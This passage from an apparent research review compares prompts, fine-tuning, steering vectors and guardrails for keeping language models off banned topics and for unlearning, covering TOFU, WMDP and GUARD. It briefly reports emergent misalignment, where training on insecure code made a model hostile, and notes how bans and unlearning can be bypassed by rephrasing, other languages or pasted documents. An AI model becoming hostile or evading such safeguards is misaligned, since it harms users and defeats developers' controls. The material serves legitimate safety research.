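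Some of the remaining mentions may be harmless. GPT-4 counted any mention, and a polite refusal usually names the thing it refuses to discuss. In Castricato and colleagues' own example of a good reply, the chatbot says it can't answer questions about American universities, and in another reply they praise, it says it is no expert in photography. A bank would probably accept "I can't discuss the lawsuit", which mentions the lawsuit but reveals nothing about it. A developer who objects even to such refusals needs a stricter instruction, and probably different training pairs.

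### Later models and single forbidden words

The pink elephant test used models from 2023. With only a prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as the specially trained OpenHermes. Newer small models also follow bans fairly well, at least bans on single words, which a program can check without a judge.

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models from 2025 play Taboo in Italian. In Taboo, a player describes a word without using five related words. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, followed the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words and in 91.2% when it did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it reasoned before answering but 72.2% when it didn't. With reasoning, it broke the rules only by using words related to a forbidden word, not the forbidden word itself.

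A ban on five listed words is easier for a model to follow than a ban on a topic, because the model can compare its draft with the list. The bank's assistant could avoid the word "lawsuit" and still write about "what happened in court".

A description in Taboo must also let someone guess the word. Candussio and colleagues gave the descriptions to Gemma and measured how often the right word was among its ten most likely guesses (counting only the word's first token). For descriptions Gemma had written itself, the rate was 11.3% when it was instructed to avoid the forbidden words and 17.0% when software blocked them as it wrote. The software also raised compliance to 96.4%. They suggest that an instruction makes the model overly cautious and its descriptions vague. Both rates are low, and the models were much worse at guessing than people, so the difference may not hold for human readers.

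The failures that remain depend heavily on how much the model expects the forbidden word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Alibaba, 2,500 questions with one natural single-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without writing "Paris". If *P₀* is the probability of the word without the ban, the chance of a violation is roughly

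$$\sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

This is 5% for a word the model would almost never have written and 45% for one it would certainly have written. Individual questions vary widely around the curve.

Naming the word sometimes backfires. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes. But in most failures the ban pushed in the right direction and not far enough. Where *P₀* was at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average in successes and by 0.19 in failures. (Some of this gap follows from the definition, because a failure requires that the word stay likely.)

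Rana's test is harsher than most uses of a ban because the model had to answer in exactly one word and couldn't decline or write "the city on the Seine". A system prompt can tell the model what to say instead, as in the grey elephant example. Rana also recommends describing the restriction without naming the word, and checking finished replies when the word is the obvious answer. The first suggestion is hard to follow for a topic like the lawsuit, because the model can't reliably avoid a lawsuit that the prompt doesn't identify.

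### AxBench and the opposite task

The pink elephants and Taboo experiments compare prompts with only one or two alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) more broadly compares prompting, fine-tuning and methods that edit a model's activations. It tests how well they make a concept appear in replies where it doesn't belong, which is the opposite of suppression, but a later experiment used the same benchmark to test suppression.

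AxBench tests two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, on lists of 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The model receives an ordinary request and has to work the concept into a helpful answer. For prompting, another model writes an instruction for each concept, which goes before the request. For fine-tuning, the model trains on 72 example replies that contain the concept. The other methods add a steering vector to the model's activations, and the researchers tune its strength separately for each concept.

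A judge model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the request (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The total is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg. A fluent, correct answer that mentions the bridge only awkwardly gets 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If the answer never mentions the bridge, *c* is 0 and so is the total, although the ordinary average of 0, 2 and 2 would be 1.33. A fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the egg also gets 0, because a zero on any of the three scores makes the total 0.

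The table averages the results over the two layers at which AxBench tests each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (best steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

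AxBench counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, although LoReFT leaves the model's original weights frozen. On average, prompting beat fine-tuning, which beat the other methods. Prompting's lead came entirely from the larger model, however, because prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller one. Prompting improved by half from the smaller model to the larger one, while LoRA got slightly worse.

Fine-tuning also used little data, 72 examples per concept compared to the 162,000 conversations in the pink elephant dataset. The examples were meant to teach a single concept rather than a general skill. The result is relevant to a developer who has to implement a new restriction in an afternoon, but it is much weaker evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve with plenty of data.

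The averages also don't show how much scores vary between replies. A method could average 1.07 by getting full marks on about 54% of requests and zero on the rest, or by getting a mediocre score on every request. This difference matters a lot for a restriction that must hold in every conversation.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object to the low scores for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards which concept each direction stands for. AxBench used labels from a public collection, which a language model had written. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched directions to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the best matches.

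With these labels, sparse autoencoders came close to AxBench's LoRA score on Gemma-2-9B for several forums, but they stayed below prompting, whose scores also rose with the new labels. That LoRA score was only 0.59, compared with 1.07 for prompting on the same model. The results also depend on selection, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept concepts for which they had found a good direction. A bank that wants a model not to mention its lawsuit starts with the topic, which the dictionary may not contain. In the Taboo experiment, where the forbidden words were chosen first, steering with a sparse autoencoder raised Gemma's compliance only to 55.7%, compared with 91.2% for an instruction.

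### Making a concept disappear

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used AxBench to test suppression. They first trained steering vectors with reference-free preference steering (RePS), using pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without it. The training aims to make the reply with the concept more likely when the vector is added to the model's activations, and the reply without it more likely when the vector's direction is removed from them.

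Write ℓ₊ for a reply's average log probability per token with the vector added, and ℓ₀ for the same average with the direction removed. Then, slightly simplified,

$$\Delta_+ = \beta\,\ell_+(y^c) - \ell_+(y) \qquad\qquad \Delta_0 = \ell_0(y) - \ell_0(y^c)$$

$$L_{\text{RePS}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_+) - \log\sigma(\Delta_0)$$

The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model gives the reply with the concept a low probability. Each half of this loss resembles DPO without the frozen reference model. DPO's reference keeps the trained model close to the original, which is useful for a chatbot that should otherwise stay the same. Wu, Yu and colleagues dropped it because a model would rarely mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so staying close to the original works against the aim.

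To suppress a concept, they applied the finished vectors with a negative sign, which pushes activations away from the concept. They compared this with a system prompt, which GPT-4o mini wrote for each concept, instructing the model to avoid anything related to it. They rewrote the users' requests to invite the concept and reversed the concept score to 2 − *c*, so a reply with no trace of the concept gets 2. They calculated the other two scores and the harmonic mean as before.

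| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Vector trained with next-token loss | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The system prompt scored highest on all four models. RePS improved on ordinary next-token training only for the two larger models. The comparison supports prompting over steering vectors for suppression, but not over fine-tuning, because it doesn't include LoRA or any other change to the weights.

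A score of 1.4 may be close to the highest possible on this test. If a user asks for something that involves the bridge, a reply that avoids the bridge can hardly answer in full. If that reply scores 2 for avoiding the concept, 2 for fluency and 1 for a partial answer, its overall score is 1.5. The table also has no row for a model that received neither a ban nor a vector, so it is hard to tell how much each method contributed to its score.

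Prompting's score for making concepts appear rose with model size, from 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B to 1.55 on Gemma-3-27B, but its score for suppressing them fell from 1.44 to 1.26. A plausible reason is that the system prompt in the suppression test bans a concept that the user asks for, and larger models are better at following both instructions. But the larger models were also tested on a different, smaller set of concepts and could write replies up to six times as long, which gave them more opportunities to mention the concept. The fall could come from the model size, the concept set or the reply length.

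Petrov and colleagues left open whether an instruction works better after a text than before it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried both positions, but only when users were trying to override the ban, and got conflicting results. The instruction worked better before the user's message in one test (0.275 versus 0.135 on the largest model) and after it in another. The model was also more likely to disclose the instruction when it came after the message. In these tests, the trained vectors generally performed at least as well as the prompts.

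### What a constant push does to other work

A system prompt can specify when a restriction applies, but a steering vector acts on every reply in the same way. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a model's other abilities. They used short versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and averaged the results over 50 AxBench concepts. They also tried adding the vector only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, instead of at every token the model reads or writes.

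| | Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | Gemma-2-9B, arithmetic | Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 74.0% | 93.0% | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| System prompt | 62.1% | 88.6% | 63.8% | 93.4% |
| Vector at every token | 54.2% | 8.6% | 41.1% | 6.6% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 55.4% | 68.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% |

Adding the vector at every token left the models almost unable to do arithmetic, probably because a worked solution takes many steps and each step builds on text that the model wrote while the vector was disturbing it. Adding the vector at only four tokens of the prompt restored most of this ability. Gemma-2-9B scored 54.2% and 55.4% on MMLU with the two versions of the intervention, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that they did about equal damage.

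These vectors and prompts all made a concept appear, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much suppressing one would reduce performance. An instruction to always bring up the Golden Gate Bridge interferes with answering multiple-choice questions, which may explain why even the system prompt lowered MMLU scores by 10 to 12 points. A ban on mentioning the bridge should lower them less, because few such questions are about it.

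How a method removes a concept probably matters too. Subtracting a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, including those unrelated to the concept. Karvonen and Marks's edit for hiring decisions left an activation unchanged if it was already at the halfway point, and it lowered MMLU scores by at most 3.7 points. The pink elephant training, which takes effect only when a prompt contains a ban, did not measurably lower scores on standard tests.

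### Training text that contains the topic

Anyone training a model to avoid a topic must decide where the topic may appear in the training text. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the desired response, regardless of what the sentence means. If a bank trains its assistant to reply "I can't discuss the lawsuit over our mortgage fees", the assistant becomes more likely to write about a lawsuit over mortgage fees. Similarly, training on a response that calls a claim false teaches the model to write out the claim. The loss rewards those words after a denial but does not specify what the model should do when the denial is missing.

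Because the formula sums only over the tokens of the response, a user's question can name the lawsuit without training the model to write about it, and the response can change the subject without repeating the name. In a preference pair, the rejected reply can also mention the topic, because training lowers that reply's probability relative to the preferred one's. Castricato and colleagues used only DPO because they considered their conversations, in which users bring up the pink elephant, unsuitable for supervised imitation.

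Sometimes a developer can't keep unwanted behaviour out of the responses, because the useful data contains it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a remedy that sounds perverse, which is to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. The developer adds an instruction *c* that calls for the behaviour, trains the model with it in place, and then leaves it out when people use the model:

$$\text{training: } \max_{\theta'} \log p(y \mid c, x; \theta') \qquad\qquad \text{use: } p(y \mid x; \theta')$$

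Context distillation does roughly the reverse of inoculation, since it trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present when it isn't. Inoculation is meant to tie what the model learns to the prompt, so that little of it remains when the prompt is removed. The cross-entropy loss may explain this. If the instruction raises the probability of an unwanted token from 0.2 to 0.7 before any training, the gradient on that token's logit falls in magnitude from 0.8 to 0.3, so training on the token tends to change the weights less.

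One of the experiments trained a model on code with security flaws, which can make a model hostile in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When the system prompt during training included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model didn't show this hostility later, either without a system prompt or with one that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

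The system prompt "You are evil" still easily brought back the hostility, and "You write insecure code" brought it back to some degree. Even "You write secure code" had an effect, although the model had learned to do the opposite. Inoculation therefore suppresses a behaviour under ordinary prompts but doesn't prevent the model from learning it.

The bank could apply this to old support transcripts that it needs for training but that mention the lawsuit. It would put "You discuss the lawsuit" before those transcripts during training and leave the line out afterwards. If it then deployed the model with the system prompt "Don't discuss the lawsuit", that prompt might bring the behaviour back. It shares most of its words with the training instruction, and the result for "You write secure code" suggests that a prompt on the same subject may be enough. The experiment didn't test bans, so this is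 only a possible risk. To check for it, the bank would have to test the model with the system prompt it intends to use, since the behaviour might not appear without a system prompt.

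## Benchmarks that compare prompting with fine-tuning for unlearning

A language model used as a chemistry tutor may never mention nerve agents and still be able to explain how to make one. Unlearning benchmarks therefore test whether a model still reveals the knowledge it was meant to unlearn, and they separately score the knowledge it should keep. Comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning mostly use three of these benchmarks. One targets a series of novels, another targets a set of invented authors, and the third targets expert knowledge related to weapons.

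### A series of novels

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. Gradient ascent gave poor results. This is to be expected, since the method also penalises ordinary English, and when it makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model can switch to "Hermione".

What they needed was the word that a model which had never read the books would have predicted. They estimated it by training a copy of the model further on the books and seeing which words became more likely. If *v* is the original model's list of scores for every possible next token and *v⁺* is the copy's, the estimate is

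$$v_{\text{generic}} = v - \alpha \max(0,\; v^{+} - v)$$

with α = 5. Suppose that after "Harry went back to class and saw" the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "the" a score of 7. If the extra training raises "Ron" to 11 and leaves "the" alone, the estimate for "Ron" drops to 5, and "the" becomes the likeliest word.

This fails when the original model already gives "Ron" such a high score that extra training can't raise it. Eldan and Russinovich therefore also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, each with a neutral replacement, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. They swapped the replacements into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. They then combined these predictions with the first estimate and fine-tuned the model to make the combined predictions when given the unaltered text. The fine-tuning took about one GPU hour, compared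 with 184,000 for pre-training.

They measured forgetting by giving the model 300 prompts to continue a scene or describe something from the books, and GPT-4 graded the continuations. A continuation that reveals a name or detail unique to the books counts five times as much as one that only brings in wizards and fantasy, and anything else counts as zero. This familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after 120 training steps. GPT-4 graded inaccurately, so they also checked the final model's continuations by hand. They measured what the model kept with seven standard tests of common sense, reading and school science, and it lost at most 2.6 points on any of them.

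When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. It made this up, as a model never trained on text about him might. A few traces of the series remained. For example, "Hogwarts" still appeared in the model's list of fictional schools.

### Authors who never existed

Nobody has a copy of Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter, so we can't measure how close the fine-tuned model came to one. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, and the task is to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Fine-tuning another copy without those authors takes little compute and shows how a model that never learned about them behaves.

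The model should keep its knowledge of the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general. TOFU measures each in three ways and takes the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a very low result on any one of them makes the overall score low.

The measure of forgetting starts from a ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a rephrased right answer}}$$

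TOFU adjusts the probabilities for answer length. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, *R* is 0.25, which suggests that the model still retains the information. TOFU compares the distribution of *R* over all these questions with that of the model that was never trained on the authors. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the test's p-value is the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference, and a value below 0.05 means it does.

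The smallest version of the task has a lenient test, because two authors have only 40 questions between them, and the gap has to reach 32.5 percentage points before the p-value drops below 0.05. Even so, none of the four fine-tuning methods that Maini and colleagues tried passed it. With 10 authors to forget, some methods reached a high forget quality, but only by severely damaging the rest of the model's knowledge, and models often began writing gibberish. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors, which corresponds to a gap of 10 percentage points. TOFU is still widely used, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

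### A proxy for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced about 4,000 four-option questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). They cover knowledge that borders on what an attacker would need, and experts removed whatever they considered sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the hazardous knowledge itself, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

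The model should keep its scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. MMLU includes related subjects, such as virology, that an imprecise method would erase too. WMDP is also stricter than TOFU because the developer may not train on the test questions, only on other text about the same subjects.

The method that Li and colleagues propose for this is fine-tuning, but it gets its direction from prompts. They ran the original model on "You are a novice at" followed by a keyword, and on "You are an expert at" followed by the same keyword, and took the difference *h* between the activations. With *M* for the activations at one layer, the loss is

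$$\| M_{\text{new}}(x_f) - (M_{\text{old}}(x_f) + c\,h) \|^2 + \alpha\, \| M_{\text{new}}(x_r) - M_{\text{old}}(x_r) \|^2$$

The loss moves the model's activations towards the novice's on text *x_f* about the hazardous subject, and keeps them where they were on ordinary text *x_r*, here from Wikipedia. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum. The accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on computer security, where guessing would give 25%. Its MMLU score dropped only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

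### One sentence in front of every question

Thaker and colleagues appear to have been the first to test prompts and filters on all three benchmarks. Their prefix, which told Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never known Harry Potter, halved the model's familiarity score, but 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered the score further. Larger models followed the prefix better. Llama-2-13B with the prefix revealed less than the 7B model did after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 with the prefix revealed less than any of the Llama models, including the fully fine-tuned one.

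The last two comparisons test prompting on a strong model against training on a weak one, so they don't show that prompting is the better method. They do suggest that prompting works better as models get better at following instructions, which also fits the results for bans on single topics.

| Llama-2-7B | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | ARC-challenge | ARC-easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.577 | 0.338 | 0.440 | 0.744 |
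| Fine-tuned, 120 steps | 0.557 | 0.328 | 0.414 | 0.724 |
| Prompted | 0.189 | 0.336 | 0.455 | 0.639 |

The prompt prefix did not reduce accuracy on the two harder science tests, ARC-challenge and OpenBookQA. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell to 0.189, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. This test is unrelated to Harry Potter and has the model pick the most sensible of four endings to a short text. A model that had only lost some common sense would score between 0.25 and 0.577, so the prefix probably interfered with how the model ranked the endings. Thaker and colleagues suggest that such models are very sensitive to how a question is asked.

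These tests covered only Llama-2-7B and one wording of the prompt. The prompt hid knowledge of the books much better on the larger models, but nobody measured its side effects there.

GPT-4 got its good score largely by refusing to answer questions about Harry Potter. A refusal and real ignorance get the same familiarity score because neither reveals any knowledge of the books. In these experiments, fine-tuned models were more likely to invent an answer, and prompted models were more likely to decline. A bank or a hospital would usually prefer a refusal, but someone who wants the model to behave as though it had never been trained on the books would have to prefer an invented answer, such as one that describes Harry Potter as a British actor.

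### Filters on the invented authors

On TOFU, the model gave the same answers with and without the prompt, perhaps because fine-tuning had taught it to recite 4,000 answers word for word. Thaker and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and filtered its answers. One filter uses another language model to judge whether an answer contains information about any of the listed authors. Another is a small classifier trained for the purpose, and the simplest searches for the authors' names.

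In the table, the figure before the slash is the share of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined to answer, and the figure after it is the share of questions about other authors that it answered correctly.

| Filter | 2 authors to forget | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
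| Trained classifier | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Search for names | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

When prompted, Llama-2-7B could not distinguish ten names from the rest and blocked almost everything. The trained classifier is also built on Llama-2-7B, with only a final layer added, so the model had the necessary information, but prompting made poor use of it.

The search for names does about as well as GPT-4 because nearly every question in TOFU contains the full name of exactly one author. Thaker and colleagues consider this a defect of the benchmark and recommend data in which the facts to forget and the facts to keep depend on each other. A real request would be harder to handle. If a bank wanted to hide a lawsuit, for example, customers might ask about "that court thing", and some facts about the lawsuit would also be facts about the bank's mortgage fees.

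The filters can't pass TOFU's test because replacing an answer with a refusal reduces the probability of the right answer to zero, so the ratio *R* has a zero in its denominator. Thaker and colleagues also say that their accuracies aren't directly comparable with the model utility scores of fine-tuning methods.

### Guardrails on the weapons questions

For WMDP, the prompt was a single instruction to answer incorrectly if the query could be used to create a weapon. Filtering the output would not work because an answer such as "B" doesn't show what the question was about. Instead, Llama-2-7B first checked whether a question touched on biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it would not, the question went to the main model with an instruction to give a random incorrect answer.

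Thaker and colleagues compared both with RMU, a version of Li and colleagues' method, using the published scores for Zephyr-7B. All figures are percentages except those in the last row.

| | Untouched | RMU | Prompt | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (lower is better) | 63.7 | 31.2 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| WMDP computer security (lower is better) | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
| WMDP chemistry (lower is better) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
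| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 46.1 | 56.6 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.10 | 6.81 | 6.48 |

Fine-tuning suppresses more on biology and computer security, where it brings the model close to random guessing. The guardrails do better on chemistry only because Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn it with RMU. They doubted that the gain would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities.

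The prompt has the worst trade-off of the three methods between suppressing dangerous knowledge and preserving general ability. It lowered the biology score by less than half as much as RMU did, yet it lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, presumably because the model deliberately missed harmless questions. RMU lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly, but the loss was concentrated in subjects close to the target. Its virology score fell to 25.9%, so the model does about as badly on ordinary virology as on the dangerous kind.

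The input filter barely lowered accuracy on neighbouring subjects, but mostly because it let so many questions through. If the model gave a wrong answer to every question the filter caught, the fall from 63.7% to 47.5% means the filter caught about a quarter of the biology questions. If the model guessed at random on them, the filter caught about 42%. Both estimates assume that the caught questions were of average difficulty. The average accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because the filtered model still answers more than half of the questions as well as the unfiltered model does, whereas RMU lowered accuracy on the subject as a whole.

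### Blocking the answer as the model writes it

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate guardrail. A small classifier first checks whether a question concerns something the model should forget. If it does, the system finds the closest matching answer in the forget set and extracts the phrases that would reveal the forgotten information. As the model writes, the system tracks several possible continuations and discards any that contain one of these phrases or whose latest word is too close in meaning to one of them.

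GUARD was compared with eight fine-tuning methods, a plain prompt, an output filter and ICUL on the two-author version of TOFU. The table shows some of the results for Llama-2-7B. The gap is the difference between the distributions of *R*, calculated from each p-value for 40 questions. Overlap measures how much of the stored answer the model still reproduces.

| | Forget quality | Gap in points | Overlap with the stored answer |
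|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 1.0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0068 | 37.5 | 0.48 |
| FLAT (the best fine-tuning method) | 0.0541 | 30 | 0.45 |
| Prompt | 0.0005 | 45 | 0.59 |
| Output filter | 0.0002 | 47.5 | 0.00 |
| GUARD | 0.1649 | 25 | 0.39 |

GUARD comes closest to the model that was never trained on the authors, but the gap of 25 points is still large. The output filter hides everything, yet it has the worst forget quality because it returns nothing, while a model without that training still gives answers that share some words with the correct ones.

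The prompt lowered the overlap from 0.99 to 0.59 on Llama-2-7B, whereas Thaker and colleagues' prompt had no effect on the same benchmark. On a smaller model, OPT-2.7B, the overlap rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76. The effect of a prompt on recited knowledge seems to depend a lot on its wording and on the model.

Deng and colleagues also used MUSE-News, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget some BBC articles and keep others. It separately scores how well the model can still quote the articles and how well it can state facts from them. Its leakage score, ideally zero, shows whether someone can tell from the model's probabilities that it was trained on the articles.

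| | Quoting | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Never trained on the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 109.6 |
| Prompt | 15.4 | 47.9 | 55.2 | −99.6 |
| Output filter | 1.1 | 0.3 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| GUARD | 4.3 | 4.9 | 55.2 | 109.6 |

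The prompt mostly stopped the model from quoting the articles, but its output still showed far more knowledge of their contents than that of a model never trained on them. Gradient ascent destroyed knowledge the model should have kept. Prompts and output filters did not change the leakage score, while GUARD moved it past zero to about the same distance on the other side. Deng and colleagues warn that the leakage score is unreliable on news because the articles it compares come from different periods.

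All three guardrails leave the score for facts to keep at exactly 55.2, but the prompt's result is suspicious. On a third test, with a Harry Potter novel, the prompted model also matches the original model to four decimal places, both on nine standard benchmarks and in how well it predicts Wikipedia text. A prefix in the model's input would have changed those numbers at least slightly, as it did in Thaker and colleagues' tests. Deng and colleagues therefore seem to have measured the side effects with the prompt removed. That would be fair for a system that adds the prompt only when a classifier calls for it, but it doesn't show the side effects of a prompt that is always there.

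The Harry Potter test also differs from Eldan and Russinovich's. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on passages from the first book, then measured forgetting by how closely a model returned to the original model's behaviour, even though the original had presumably been trained on text about Harry Potter. On Llama-2-7B, the gap from the original was 0.49 with the prompt, between 0.20 and 0.53 with fine-tuning methods, and 0.14 with GUARD. By this measure, an ordinary prompt was about as good as a mediocre fine-tuning method.

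### Training a model to forget on request

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to obey a request to forget, much as the pink elephant training taught one to obey a ban. The method in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* puts a word between two special markers in front of the question. If the word is "Paris" and the question asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot". If the word is "Japan", it should answer as usual. With *u* for the marked word, *q* for the question and *r* for the normal answer, the loss is

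$$L = -\sum_{\text{related}} \log P(\text{“forgot”} \mid u, q) \; - \sum_{\text{unrelated}} \log P(r \mid u, q)$$

A company could use one model for everybody and add the markers only when an outsider asks. Training took about ten minutes on several large graphics processors, and scores on standard tests such as HellaSwag hardly changed.

The tests below use questions about real authors, which are similar to the training questions, and questions about general facts, a type not used in training. The figure before the slash is the share of related questions to which the model replied "forgot", and the figure after it is the share of unrelated questions the model answered correctly.

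| | Authors | General facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, instruction only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction and exemplars | 90% / 25% | 95.7% / 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained | 85% / 80% | 92.3% / 42.7% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction and exemplars | 35% / 40% | 9.4% / 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 90% / 75% | 46.2% / 74.4% |

An answer counts as forgetting only if it uses the word "forgot". A prompted model that declines to discuss Paris therefore scores zero, so the first row is weak evidence of whether the instruction hid anything. The row's zero for unrelated questions is also odd, since Llama 2 surely knows some of those answers. The strict answer format may be the cause.

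The exemplars make the test of prompting fairer because they show the model which word to use. With them, Llama-2-7B answered "forgot" to nearly every question. Fine-tuning taught it to distinguish related questions from unrelated ones, at least when the questions were about authors. On general facts, the fine-tuned Llama still refused too many questions, while the fine-tuned Mistral refused too few.

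All the scores on authors are multiples of five, so there were probably about 20 questions of each kind. A second table in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* gives the trained Llama-2-7B 95% and 85% on authors instead of 85% and 80%, which with 20 questions is a difference of one or two answers. How well the training transfers to new subjects also depends on the training data. After training on questions about famous dead people, Mistral forgot on request every time within that dataset, but only 14.5% of the time outside it.

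### What the scores can prove

No guardrail achieves unlearning in the strict sense, because the forget set's influence stays in the weights. Maini and colleagues exclude in-context unlearning from TOFU for this reason, calling it prompt engineering that gives no real privacy to someone who invokes the right to be forgotten, the legal right to have personal data deleted.

TOFU, like the main scores of the other two benchmarks, evaluates only the model's output. Thaker and colleagues reply that this is appropriate when users can reach a model only through a company's servers, since a guardrail can then protect the data from them as well as fine-tuning would. Researchers who believe that changing the weights is better for some other reason need a measure that shows it.

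Thaker and colleagues assume that users are "honest but curious", meaning that they ask ordinary questions about the forgotten subject but don't craft inputs to break the protection. They concede that a prompt alone may be easier to break than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also fail when questions are asked in an unexpected way. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model which had unlearned Harry Potter readily gave facts about him when asked in Russian.

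A more awkward problem for deletion requests is that guardrails can require a company to keep the data it was asked to delete. GUARD looks up the answer it has to hide, so the company must store that answer, and ICUL puts the record in the prompt. Even the search for names needs a list of everyone who wants to be forgotten, and Thaker and colleagues expect guardrails to get slower and less reliable as such lists grow. They think prompts can be useful as a stopgap until the company can fine-tune, and as an easy way to produce training examples for that fine-tuning.

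*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, a position paper by several of the same researchers later in 2024, examined the fine-tuned models. Small, harmless changes to the test questions brought back supposedly forgotten information or exposed damage that the original scores had not shown. Questions that loosely linked information to be forgotten with information to be kept were especially effective. A good score on one of these benchmarks may therefore depend as much on the set of questions as on the unlearning method.

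Knowledge removed from a model's weights can also come back through the prompt, a problem that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named "ununlearning" in 2024. If a pupil pastes a paper on nerve agents into the conversation, a tutor whose weights no longer hold that knowledge can still explain the paper and answer questions about it, provided it has kept the rest of its chemistry. Removing the general chemistry would prevent this but would also ruin the tutor. A developer who wants to stop it therefore has to filter the model's inputs and outputs, even after fine-tuning.

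## Measurements of what remains inside the model

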